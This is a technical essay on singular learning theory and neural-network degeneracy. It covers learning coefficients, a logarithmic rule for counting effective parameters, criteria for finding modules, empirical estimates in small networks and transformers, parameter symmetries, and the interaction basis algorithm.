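The simplest test case is the loss w²a², where w is fixed and a lies between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε while a lies between −√ε/w and √ε/w. For ε below w² this interval has length 2√ε/w, and for larger ε it covers the whole range, with length 2. Dividing by 2 gives the share of the range with low loss. The logarithm of this share, divided by log ε, is

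1/2 − log w / log ε

Twice this value is 1 − 2 log w / log ε, which agrees with the rule for g = 1.

But Bushnaq and colleagues define λ(ε) as a slope, the derivative of log V with respect to log ε. For the loss w²a² the slope is 0 for ε above w² and 1/2 for ε below it. It jumps at ε = w² and takes no value in between. By the paper's own definition, a connection either counts as a whole effective parameter or doesn't count at all. The table compares the two measures at ε = 0.0001:

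| Weight w | Length of low-loss interval | Bits to specify it | Count by the rule | Count by the slope, 2λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 6.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 0 | jumps between 0 and 1 |

The rule is better understood as a statement about volume. Lau and colleagues measure the complexity of a low-loss region by the number of bits needed to pick it out of its surroundings, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its share of the volume. In the table, the rule's count is proportional to this number of bits. For two connections of weight 0.1, the low-loss region is a disc that takes 7.0 bits to specify, close to the 6.6 bits for one connection of weight 1. The slope, however, gives two effective parameters for the pair and one for the single connection.

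We can also recover the rule by averaging the slope λ(ε) over cutoffs from 1 down to 0.0001 on a logarithmic scale. The connection of weight 0.1 has a slope of 0 over the first half of this range and 1/2 over the second half. Its average slope is therefore 1/4, and twice this is 1/2.

Volume is the more relevant measure for learning. A Bayesian learner with n data points weights a region roughly by its volume at a loss of 1/n, and the slope at that loss doesn't directly affect the weighting. With 10,000 data points, a connection of weight 1 reduces a solution's volume about a hundredfold, and a connection of weight 0.1 reduces it about tenfold. The logarithmic rule is therefore a reasonable way to compare two networks at a given amount of data, although it does not give their effective parameter counts as the paper defines them.

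The rule also depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply the value of a mediating node by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, the network computes the same function, but a weight of 1 becomes 0.1 and its count may fall from 1 to 1/2. The paper assumes that every node would remove a similar number of degrees of freedom if its connection had weight 1, which is plausible only if the nodes are on a common scale.

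### Connections whose weights can change

The rule treats the weight of a connection as fixed, but training can change it. Suppose w can also take any value between −1 and 1. A weaker connection leaves more room for a, since the low-loss interval has length 2√ε/w, but small weights occupy less of the range of w. For ε = 0.0001, these two effects cancel exactly, so weights between 0.01 and 0.1 account for as much low-loss volume as weights between 0.1 and 1. A learner with a uniform prior would therefore not favour the weaker range, although the rule for fixed weights suggests that it should.

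The result is different if the connection constrains many parameters. Let the mediating node be a weighted sum of ten independent inputs with weights a₁, …, a₁₀, and let the correct output be zero. The loss is then proportional to

w²(a₁² + … + a₁₀²)

If w is 1, all ten weights have to stay near zero and λ is 5. If w is 0, the ten weights are free, and λ is 1/2 by the product rule. A Bayesian learner with enough data would strongly favour the solution without the connection.

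The case for modularity is therefore strongest for connections that constrain many parameters and carry values that module 2 does not need.

### A criterion for finding modules

Bushnaq and colleagues turn the logarithmic rule into a method for finding modules. They represent the network as a graph, with activations as nodes and the strengths of their interactions as links. They then propose to look for the division of the graph into modules with the smallest sum of

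log(wᵢ/√ε)

over the links between modules, ignoring links weaker than √ε. A division with a small sum should leave the modules' free directions largely independent of each other.

This can give a different answer from adding up the strengths. Suppose we can divide a network either by cutting one link of strength 1 or by cutting five links of strength 0.05. The five weak links have a total strength of 0.25. At ε = 0.0001 each of them counts as 0.35, or 1.75 in total, so cutting the strong link is better by the criterion. At ε = 0.01 the weak links fall below √ε and count as zero, so cutting them is better. As ε goes to zero, every link's count approaches 1 whatever its strength, and the criterion minimises the number of links between modules.

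A search also needs a rule about the number or size of the modules. Without one, the whole network could count as a single module. There would then be no links between modules and the sum would be zero, which no other division can improve on.

The criterion's main assumption is that the constraints from different mediating nodes are independent, so that their contributions add. Bushnaq and colleagues expect such independence to be rare in practice and describe the result as a rough approximation. The error can be large when nodes carry the same information. Suppose module 2 reads 100 fixed copies of one activation, each through a link of strength 0.1. At ε = 0.0001, the criterion counts 50 times the contribution of a link of strength 1. However, keeping one copy fixed keeps them all fixed. In the constrained loss, the 100 penalties of 0.01 add up to a single penalty of 1, so the correct contribution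 is that of one link of strength 1.

One purpose of describing the network in a different basis is to remove such redundancy before the search, which should make the assumption more realistic. Apollo Research called the criterion preliminary when it published the work. In its own tests, it found modules in a small network trained on modular addition but none in language models.

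## Evidence from trained networks

Experiments could check two claims in the argument for modularity, that learning coefficients add when a network's parts interact little and that training tends to produce networks with such parts. Since 2023 researchers have estimated learning coefficients for many small networks and a few language models. Others have looked for modules with methods that don't involve degeneracy.

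### How reliable the estimates are

Most measurements of learning coefficients use the sampling method of Lau and colleagues, which records the average loss at random points near the trained parameters. If the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a separate block of parameters, the sampler moves each block independently, so the estimates for the blocks add up exactly to the estimate for the whole network, even if every estimate is wrong. Additivity is therefore evidence that the parts don't interact, but not that the estimates are accurate.

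Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the method on networks with known learning coefficients. One type of network multiplies 100 inputs by two matrices with r nodes between them, which gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The estimates for 20 values of r followed a curve with leading terms 87.3r − 0.43r², so both terms were 13 to 14 percent too small.

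The estimates were also too low for polynomials of degree up to 1,000, fitted to 500 data points. The loss cutoff probably explains this better than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials may coincide on the limited range of inputs, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ is never larger than a millionth, so its coefficient can change a great deal with little effect on the loss. Also, 500 data points can't determine more than 500 coefficients. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) derives a similar limit for language models, where the estimates are insensitive to patterns in the data below a certain amplitude, which depends on the temperature of the sampler.

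Estimates of λ can be negative, although λ cannot. Ji and colleagues explain this with the loss ½(u − b)², which has λ = 1/2, when the sampler starts from u = 0 instead of the minimum at b. If the loss has a weight of 10 and the pull towards the starting point has a weight of 1, the estimate is about 0.45 − 4.96b². It is negative once b exceeds 0.3, because the sampler finds parameters with a lower loss than the starting point. This can happen in any network whose training stopped before it reached a minimum.

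### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

In one small network, we can compare exact coefficients for solutions with different numbers of parts. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that compresses several inputs into two hidden values and then reconstructs them. This requires superposition, which means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each input has one bias and two weights, and we can draw the two weights as an arrow in the plane. At many points where the gradient is zero, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

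With six inputs the network has 18 parameters. The hexagon represents all six inputs, and its only free direction is a rotation of the whole figure, so it has 17 effective parameters and λ = 8.5. The pentagon leaves one input out, which frees that input's two weights and its bias, so λ = 7. Each further corner adds 3/2:

| Polygon | Learning coefficient λ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 14 |
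| Hexagon | 8.5 | 17 |
| Heptagon | 10 | 20 |
| Octagon | 11.5 | 23 |

The learning coefficient grows by a fixed amount per feature, even though the features are not independent. The loss depends on the angles between the arrows that represent them, so moving one arrow changes the best position for its neighbours. The amounts add because the loss rises quadratically in every direction except those that leave it unchanged, and each new feature adds three directions in which the loss rises, whether or not that feature interacts with the others.

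Chen and colleagues also tested whether these coefficients predict which solution the Bayesian posterior favors. The free-energy formula predicts a change from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. When they sampled from the posterior with different amounts of data, the change occurred between 600 and 700.

Stochastic gradient descent behaved differently. In 400 training runs, the loss stayed for long periods near the values for the known polygons and their variants, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated coefficient. But Chen and colleagues never saw a run change from pentagon to hexagon. Some runs instead moved from the pentagon to a variant in which the unused input has a positive bias. This variant has the same coefficient as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss, 0.062 compared with 0.048, so with enough data the Bayesian posterior would favor the hexagon.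 Because the loss fell at every transition, the runs also provide no evidence about which solution training is more likely to reach when two have equal loss, and the argument for modularity depends on this.

### Circuits and memorised examples

Networks that learn addition modulo a prime p solve the task with several circuits, which researchers can count. Each circuit uses trigonometric functions of a different frequency. Participants at a hackathon in October 2023 estimated the learning coefficients of such networks, averaging five runs for each prime. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on random tables, which a network can only memorise.

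For the networks that had learned to add, the estimate was about 8p, twice what the participants had predicted for a network with a single circuit. For the networks that memorised, it grew with the square of the table's size, p. Up to p = 25, it was close to 0.8p², the number of training examples, apart from a constant. At p = 25, the two formulas give about 200 and 500.

The estimate for memorisation rises by about one for each additional example. Independent blocks, one per example, would produce this result, but so would shared weights if each example added the same number of constraints.

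The circuits did not behave additively. At p = 53, networks had between four and seven circuits, yet their estimated learning coefficients were within about 10 percent of each other. If every circuit were an independent block of the same size, seven circuits would have a coefficient 75 percent higher than four. The participants' explanation, which resembles the product rule, is that if one or two circuits are enough to keep the loss low, the parameters of the rest are free. The coefficient then depends on the sufficient set with the lowest coefficient, not on the total. They noted that a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than this explanation implies. They also expected the result to hold only for a certain range of penalties on large weights.

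### Neurons in quadratic networks

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give a formula for the same task that adds over neurons. Their network has 2p inputs, K hidden neurons that square their input, and p outputs. At a typical solution they find

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. One rescaling of these weights doesn't change the neuron's output, so it has 3p − 1 effective parameters. The neurons' learning coefficients add if their effects on the outputs are linearly independent, the same condition that applies to modules with summed outputs. The condition must fail in very wide networks, because the p outputs are quadratic functions with a total of p²(2p + 1) polynomial coefficients. For p = 53, the effective parameters outnumber these polynomial coefficients once the network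 has more than about 1,900 neurons.

The training data impose a much lower limit. With p = 53 and 40 percent of all pairs in the training set, there are about 1,120 examples with 53 outputs each, or 59,500 output values. At a typical solution, the effective parameter count on the training data cannot exceed this number. The formula exceeds it above about 380 neurons, and for the 1,024 neurons in the main experiment it gives 162,000 effective parameters. The formula therefore can't give the learning coefficient of the training loss, which Cullen and colleagues estimated.

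Their estimates rose linearly with p and K, as the formula predicts, although they treat the absolute values as uncertain by an unknown factor. They conclude that a wide network is not a small solution with idle neurons attached. By contrast, the hackathon participants found only slightly higher estimates for networks more than three times as large. The two experiments used different architectures and sampler settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

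Cullen and colleagues also use learning coefficients to explain grokking, the late switch from memorising the training examples to using a rule that works on new ones. They describe it as a move from a higher coefficient to a lower one, but their formulas give the opposite order. The coefficient for memorisation is at most pK/2, which is less than the K(3p − 1)/2 for the general rule. The two values aren't comparable, because the formula for memorisation holds the hidden neurons' incoming weights fixed and counts only the outgoing ones.

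The measurements support their description better than the formulas do. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on new examples improved and training accuracy hardly changed. But the networks were trained with a small penalty on large weights, so the decline doesn't show that degeneracy caused the switch.

### Measuring one component at a time

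For language models, researchers have mostly measured individual components. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) let only one component's weights vary and hold all the others at their trained values. The refined coefficient is the local learning coefficient in this smaller space. They can also compute the loss on a different kind of text, which shows how precisely the component's weights must be set for that text.

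They applied this to the 16 attention heads of a two-layer transformer. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as closing a bracket, had low coefficients, and heads that memorise many common word sequences had high ones. When a clustering algorithm grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed during training, the groups matched the heads' functions. Two induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, had nearly the same coefficients on ordinary text but different ones on code.

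Like the coefficients of separately frozen modules, these values need not add up to the coefficient of the whole network. Three losses at the origin show what can happen:

| Loss | First parameter alone | Second parameter alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁² + b₂² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (b₁ + b₂)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The sum of the refined coefficients is too high if two parameters can replace each other, and too low if each is free only while the other stays at zero. These errors can cancel, as they do for the loss (b₁ + b₂)² + w₁²w₂². Its λ is 1 and its four refined coefficients also sum to 1, although b₁ and b₂ are not independent, and neither are w₁ and w₂.

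Ji and colleagues found a 5.8 percent gap between the joint estimate for attention heads in Pythia-1B and the sum of the separate estimates. That gap therefore shows little overlap only if the loss is close to quadratic. Otherwise, larger errors in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out. Ji and colleagues also point out that removing components is a different test. If two components back each other up, removing both does more harm than the two separate removals combined.

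### Susceptibilities

One can detect interaction between two blocks from the covariance of their losses, without summing learning coefficients. If the blocks are independent, a Bayesian learner's distribution over parameters is the product of one distribution for each block, so their losses vary independently and have zero covariance.

The closest measurements are of susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted from physics in *Structural Inference*. A susceptibility measures how the expected loss of one component responds to a small change in the data, such as a larger share of computer code. It equals minus the covariance between the component's loss and the change in total loss that the new data would cause. It therefore relates a component to a kind of data rather than to another component.

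Susceptibilities between independent blocks can also be nonzero, because the definition counts a component's loss only where all other parameters have their trained values. For example, suppose the loss is u² + v², both parameters are trained to zero, and the new data add weight only to u². Then u stays closer to zero, so more of the distribution counts towards the loss of v. This makes the susceptibility of v positive, even though the new data have no effect on v.

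Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a transformer with three million parameters, using 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of several datasets. In the strongest pattern of variation in each layer, all heads responded in nearly the same way. This pattern accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. One term in the definition of susceptibility varies across tokens in the same way for every head, which may explain part of this uniformity.

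The next pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the rest. The same separation appeared in all four networks trained from different random starting points. Susceptibilities can thus identify a group of heads that work together, even though the group's distinctive response is much smaller than the response all heads share.

Later studies use susceptibilities mainly to sort data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by the responses of 16 heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) does this for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and finds clusters such as sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats all attention heads of a model as a single component, so it can't compare them. Wang and Murfet also intervened in training.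 They found the tokens that most strongly engage the induction circuit and changed how the circuit formed by reweighting those tokens. All this work relates components to data, so it leaves open whether the losses of two components vary independently.

### Do trained networks become modular?

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues looked for modules in the weights themselves. They treated neurons as the nodes of a graph and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of its links, then searched for groups with strong links inside and weak links outside. To score a division into groups, they calculated the share of each group's link strength that goes outside the group and added up these shares. With two groups of equal size, the score is 0 if the groups are unconnected and about 1 if we assign neurons at random.

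Trained networks were typically more modular by this score than untrained ones. They were often also more modular than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions, so the arrangement of the weights matters, not only their sizes. Rewarding a good score during training made simple networks more modular still, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training had therefore not reached some more modular solutions that performed nearly as well.

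The score is a limited test of the degeneracy argument. Two equivalent ReLU networks can score differently because their weights are scaled differently. The score also compares groups of neurons, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues allow modules made of arbitrary directions in activation space.

Wang and colleagues observed something like modules forming in their transformer. They measured how much each second-layer head reads from the directions that each first-layer head writes to. Late in training, the links among heads that memorise word sequences strengthened, while their links to the induction heads weakened. This is how a module would develop, but these heads had first memorised sequences separately and only later began to work together.

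### Other explanations for modularity

Several explanations of modularity don't involve degeneracy. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed that networks evolve to be modular because connections are penalized. In their computer simulations of evolution, networks selected for both performance and few connections became significantly more modular than networks selected for performance alone. Most neural networks are trained with a penalty on large weights, which may act as a mild penalty on connections.

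In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon attributed modularity to changing goals. They evolved circuits for logical tasks and repeatedly switched between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways. These circuits became modular, whereas circuits evolved for a fixed goal generally did not. A language model's training objective stays the same, but each batch of text requires a different mix of skills, so a similar effect is conceivable.

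A third explanation is that modular networks learn from fewer examples. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy and colleagues (2024) argue that on modular tasks, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the task's dimension, while a modular network avoids this growth. This explanation is hard to separate from degeneracy, because a lower learning coefficient also reduces the amount of data a Bayesian learner needs. Sample efficiency also doesn't explain how gradient descent would find a modular solution when other solutions fit the training data equally well.

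No published experiment appears to separate these explanations from degeneracy, or to test the modularity argument directly. A direct test would need a task with modular and non-modular solutions that have the same training loss. Researchers would estimate the learning coefficient of each solution with all parameters free to vary, including those between modules, and count how often training produces each kind. Training without a weight penalty would rule out connection costs, and keeping the task fixed would rule out changing goals. If degeneracy is the cause, changes to the data that reverse the order of the coefficients should also reverse which solution training produces more often, as happened when Wang and Murfet changed the data for their bracket task.

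## Three sources of degeneracy inside a network

A network's weights are a bad starting point for finding modules because they describe its computation poorly. A large weight has no effect if its input neuron never fires, and two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for structures inside a network that make some of its weights redundant. They identify three: dependence among a layer's activations, dependence among the output's sensitivities to a layer, and ReLU neurons that fire on the same inputs. They conjecture that a description with no redundancy would need only as many numbers as the network has effective parameters.

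### The gradient of a single weight

Take two neighbouring layers of a fully connected network. Neuron j in the earlier layer has the activation f_j(x) on input x. Neuron i in the next layer computes a weighted sum, its preactivation, and then applies its nonlinear operation:

p_i(x) = Σ_j W_ij f_j(x)

A bias is the weight on an extra activation that always equals 1.

The Jacobian of the layer is a matrix of derivatives that measures how sensitive the outputs are to the preactivations. Its entry J_ki(x) is the rate at which output k changes with p_i. If we change the weight W_ij by a small amount δ, the preactivation p_i changes by δf_j(x), and output k changes by about J_ki(x)f_j(x)δ. The derivative of output k with respect to the weight is therefore an activation times a Jacobian entry:

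∂(output k)/∂W_ij = J_ki(x) f_j(x)

The behavioural loss is flat to second order along a direction exactly when moving along it leaves every output unchanged to first order on every input in the data. Some weighted sum of the products of activations and Jacobian entries is then zero for all inputs and outputs. This can happen because the activations are linearly dependent, so that one of them is a weighted sum of the others, or because the Jacobian entries are linearly dependent.

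### Dependent activations

Suppose the earlier layer has four neurons and the next layer has three, with 12 weights between them. Suppose also that f₄ = f₁ + f₂ on every input in the data. A neuron in the next layer with the weights 2, −1, 5 and 3 then computes

2f₁ − f₂ + 5f₃ + 3f₄ = 5f₁ + 2f₂ + 5f₃

so the weights 5, 2, 5 and 0 would give the same result. More generally, we can add any number t to the first two weights and subtract t from the fourth. Each of the three neurons can have its own t, so there are three free directions, and the 12 weights amount to at most nine effective parameters. A second dependence would free three more. In general, each linear dependence among the activations frees as many weights as the next layer has neurons. These directions do not interact with each other, because the preactivations stay exactly the same however far we move along them.

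To find such dependences, we can use the Gram matrix of the activations, which contains their averaged products:

G_jj' = (1/n) Σ_x f_j(x) f_j'(x)

The average square of a weighted sum Σ c_j f_j is cᵀGc. It is zero exactly when c is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue zero, as (1, 1, 0, −1) is in the example.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists two special cases that it calls accidental symmetries. If a ReLU neuron never fires, its activation is always zero, so its outgoing weights can change without affecting the network's output. If two neurons are identical, we can shift outgoing weight from one to the other as long as the sum stays the same.

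The dependence only has to hold on the training data, so the freed weights may matter on new inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a penalty on large weights reduces this problem, because it pushes the weights that read an unused direction towards zero. If a new input varies along that direction, the variation doesn't affect the network's output. But the penalty doesn't produce the simplest weights. In the example, the equivalent weights with the smallest sum of squares are 2.67, −0.33, 5 and 2.33, none of which is zero.

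### Dependent Jacobians

In the same pair of layers, suppose the rest of the network uses only p₁ − p₂ and p₃. Raising p₁ and p₂ by the same amount then has no effect on the output. Adding t to the weights that neurons 1 and 2 place on any one of the four earlier activations does this, so there are four flat directions. In general, each linear dependence among the Jacobian entries gives as many flat directions as the earlier layer has neurons. We can find these dependences from the Gram matrix of the Jacobians, just as we find dependences among the activations from their Gram matrix.

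Softmax causes degeneracy in every language model. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, we can add the same vector to the weights that produce each score without changing the probabilities. If the final layer reads 1,000 activations, this gives 1,000 free directions.

Those directions are completely free, but others that come from dependent Jacobians are free only to second order. Changing the weights that read a layer's activations doesn't change those activations, but it can change the Jacobian. For example, suppose a network computes the preactivation wx and outputs its square. At w = 0, the Jacobian of the output with respect to the preactivation is zero, so the behavioural loss is flat in w to second order. But the output is w²x², so the loss rises as w⁴, and w counts as half an effective parameter instead of none.

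Two directions that are each exactly free on their own can also interact. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b can have the loss a²b², which is zero on the cross formed by the axes. When both weights are zero, b is free because the hidden activation is always zero, and a is free because the Jacobian from the hidden activation to the output is zero.

### Neurons that fire on the same inputs

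Suppose the data contain only the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a layer has two ReLU neurons with preactivations x + 0.5 and x − 0.5. Both neurons fire only on the positive inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call such neurons synchronised. On these data, the pair acts like a linear layer that switches on and off as a whole, so we can mix the two neurons and undo the mixing afterwards.

For example, we can replace the first preactivation with the sum of the two, which is 2x. If the outgoing weights to some output are v₁ and v₂, we also replace v₂ with v₂ − v₁. When both neurons fire, the output is

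2x·v₁ + (x − 0.5)(v₂ − v₁) = (x + 0.5)v₁ + (x − 0.5)v₂

which is the same as before. The new first neuron still fires only on the positive inputs, so nothing changes on the data. On an input of 0.2, which is not in the data, the output falls from 0.7v₁ to 0.4v₁.

We could have added any positive multiple of the second preactivation to the first, or of the first to the second. These two additions, with the two rescalings that every pair of ReLU neurons allows, give four free directions. A block of k synchronised neurons has a k×k mixing matrix and therefore k² free directions, k of which are rescalings. Ten neurons that all fire on different inputs have ten free directions, two blocks of five have 50, and a single block of ten has 100. Bushnaq and colleagues require the entries of the mixing matrix to be non-negative, which guarantees that the neurons keep firing on the same inputs. This limits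 how far the weights can move but doesn't change the number of free directions.

Attention heads have a similar freedom. A head's attention pattern determines how much it reads from each earlier word, and its value and output matrices determine what it passes on. If two heads have the same attention pattern on all the data, we can mix their value matrices and undo the mixing in their output matrices. With 64 dimensions per head, each head always has 64² = 4,096 free directions in its value and output matrices. Two heads with the same pattern have 128² = 16,384 together, which is 8,192 more than they would have with different patterns.

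### Overlapping counts

The three counts can include the same free direction twice, so their sum can be too large. Suppose the two synchronised neurons above feed two outputs. The network has eight parameters: two input weights, two biases and four outgoing weights. When the neurons fire, each output is a linear function of x with a slope and an intercept. The behaviour on the data therefore fixes four numbers and leaves four degrees of freedom, as the k² rule predicts.

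With only one output there are six parameters, and the behaviour fixes two numbers, so there are again four degrees of freedom. But the Jacobians are now dependent too, because both neurons affect the single output in a fixed proportion, and this gives two flat directions, one for the input x and one for the constant 1. Adding these to the four from synchronisation would give six and leave no effective parameters.

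Bushnaq and colleagues warn about double counting and propose a correction for dependent activations. They count s² free directions for a block, where s is the number of dimensions that its preactivations span. In the example with one output, s is 2, so the correction leaves the total at six.

For a single block of k neurons that feeds the outputs directly, linear algebra gives the exact number of flat directions. Let the block have p inputs and q outputs, and let its outgoing weights span t dimensions. If the inputs on which the block fires span all p dimensions, the number is

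q(k − s) + p(k − t) + st

The terms come from dependent activations, dependent Jacobians and synchronisation. With one output, t is 1 and the formula correctly gives 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. Synchronisation therefore contributes st, which equals s² only if the preactivations and the outgoing weights span the same number of dimensions.

### Nearly dependent activations and neurons

In a trained network, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrices are rarely exactly zero, so the counts depend on the loss cutoff ε. Suppose the activations have a root-mean-square size of a along some direction. Changing a weight on this direction by δ changes the preactivation by about δa. If the outputs change with the preactivation at a slope of about 1, the behavioural loss rises by about δ²a², so the weight can move by about √ε/a before the loss reaches the cutoff.

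If a is below √ε (0.01 when ε = 0.0001), the weight can move by 1 or more, and Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as free. As with weak connections between modules, this concerns volume, not the slope λ(ε).

Two neurons can also be nearly synchronised. If they disagree on only a few inputs, mixing them raises the loss in proportion to the mean squared error that the disagreement causes. For example, if they disagree on 1 percent of inputs and their preactivations there are about 0.1, the mean squared error is about 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. Disagreements matter less near the point where a neuron switches on.

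### From free directions to absent interactions

Redundant weights make a network look more connected than it needs to be. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that each degree of freedom from dependent activations or synchronised neurons, apart from the rescalings, allows a description of the network with at least one fewer interaction between adjacent layers.

For dependent activations, the proof uses the free directions to set weights to zero. In the example with four neurons feeding into three, we can replace f₄ with f₁ + f₂ wherever it appears. This sets the fourth neuron's three outgoing weights to zero, one for each free direction. The result is not unique, since we could have eliminated the first or second neuron instead.

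For synchronised neurons, the proof changes the coordinates of the layer. The preactivations x + 0.5 and x − 0.5 each depend on both the input x and the constant 1. Half their sum is x, and their difference is 1. Each of these new coordinates depends on only one of the two, so two of the four interactions disappear. This matches the two free directions the pair has in addition to its rescalings. Repeating both steps from the first layer to the last gives a sparser description of the whole network.

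The second step treats the new coordinates as preactivations and applies the ReLU to them. This works only if they are positive exactly when the original neurons fire, a condition the proof leaves out. In the example, the difference of the preactivations is 1 on every input, so a ReLU would pass it on even when both neurons are off. Keeping the original on–off pattern as a separate switch fixes this, but the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network.

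The theorem doesn't cover dependent Jacobians, and the procedure is awkward to use when dependences are only approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis for practical use. It removes directions that come from dependent activations and Jacobians, but it doesn't address synchronised neurons.

### Symmetries and other free directions

Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. The survey by Zhao and colleagues covers a wider class of redundancies they call parameter-space symmetries, which are invertible transformations of the parameters that leave the loss unchanged. Some are discrete. For example, the function stays the same if we swap two neurons together with all their weights, or flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, but these are separate copies of a solution, not directions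 in which it can move, so they do not change the learning coefficient.

Other symmetries are continuous but don't require any of the three structures. A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, so its output doesn't change if we double all the weights before it. In an attention head, the query and key matrices together determine the attention pattern, which stays the same if we transform one matrix and undo the change in the other.

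Single weights can be free as well. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe pairs of neurons in adjacent layers that never fire together. Consider a neuron that computes

ReLU(w·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1)

for inputs between −2 and 2. On negative inputs, the weight w multiplies zero. On positive inputs, the neuron stays off as long as w is at most 1/2. Any such w gives the same function, although neither the activations nor the Jacobians are linearly dependent. The product of the activation and the Jacobian entry is zero on every input because one or the other always is.

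Such freedoms are common even before training. Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random ReLU networks for each of several architectures and estimated each network's functional dimension, the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function. Among networks of depth 4, the share with the maximum dimension rose from 25 percent at width 5 to 66 percent at width 15. At depth 6, the share was 1 to 5 percent.

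Grigsby and colleagues found that in some architectures the functional dimensions clustered at values about one network width apart, but they did not explain why. Dependent activations may be the cause, since each dependence frees as many weights as the next layer has neurons. A dead neuron in the last hidden layer would have nearly the same effect, because these networks have a single output, so the neuron has only one outgoing weight.

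Parameter settings that compute the same function can have different functional dimensions. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) give examples in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*.

Weights in different layers can also compensate for each other. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of compensating changes for layers with more neurons than data points. Each change alters the incoming and outgoing weights of some neurons and adjusts the outgoing weights of others to restore the outputs.

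For example, a network with three inputs, 20 sigmoid neurons, two outputs and no biases has 100 weights. Ten data points give 20 output values, which typically impose 20 constraints on the weights and leave 80 free directions. The 20 activations typically span ten dimensions, so there are ten dependences. Each frees two weights, which accounts for only 20 of the 80 directions. The other two structures contribute nothing, because the Jacobians are typically independent and sigmoid neurons don't switch on and off. The construction of Zhao and colleagues gives 50 directions, because it can change all five weights of each of ten neurons.

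They also trained a program to find compensating changes in Pythia-1B. It altered the incoming weights of one neuron and the outgoing weights of others, and the model's outputs on a sequence of 16 tokens changed about 129 times less than under random weight changes of similar size. This shows that the method works in a language model, but not that such compensating changes are common over a full training set. With only 16 tokens, any layer with more than 16 neurons has dependent activations. A training set contains far more tokens than a layer has neurons, so the activations need not be dependent.

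For some simple architectures, mathematicians have proved that the known symmetries account for every way of representing the same function. The survey cites such results for tanh networks, where swaps and sign flips are the only symmetries under certain conditions. No complete list exists for ReLU networks or most modern architectures.

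## The interaction basis and how it removes degenerate directions

When a layer's activations or Jacobians are dependent, some directions in the layer contribute nothing to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis, a set of coordinates for the layer that omits these directions. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and the coordinates are ordered by their effect on the output. Parameter settings that differ only in arbitrary ways, such as the scale of a neuron, should give the same coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a network is easier to interpret in this basis than neuron by neuron.

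### The algorithm

The method needs two matrices for each layer. One is G, the Gram matrix of the activations, which measures how large the activations are in each direction. The other is M, which measures how strongly the output responds to each direction:

M_jj' = (1/n) Σ_x Σ_k (∂(output k)/∂f_j)(∂(output k)/∂f_j')

The Gram matrix of the Jacobians in the previous section used derivatives with respect to the next layer's preactivations. M instead uses derivatives taken one step further back, through the weights, so it also reveals directions that the weights map to zero.

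The algorithm has four steps:

1. Rotate the activations so that the average product of any two different coordinates is zero. In symbols, write G = UᵀDU, where U is a rotation and D is diagonal, and use the coordinates Uf. Drop every coordinate whose entry in D is zero.
2. Whiten the remaining coordinates by dividing each one by its root-mean-square size, so that all have a mean square of 1. This gives f̃ = D^(−1/2)Uf.
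3. Express M in the whitened coordinates, which gives M̃ = D^(1/2)UMUᵀD^(1/2). Write M̃ = VᵀΛV, with V a rotation and Λ diagonal, and rotate again to Vf̃. Drop every coordinate whose entry in Λ is zero.
4. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its entry in Λ. The result is f̂ = Λ^(1/2)Vf̃.

Bushnaq and colleagues write the exponents inconsistently. One of their formulas multiplies by the root-mean-square size in step 2, but their text makes clear they mean to divide.

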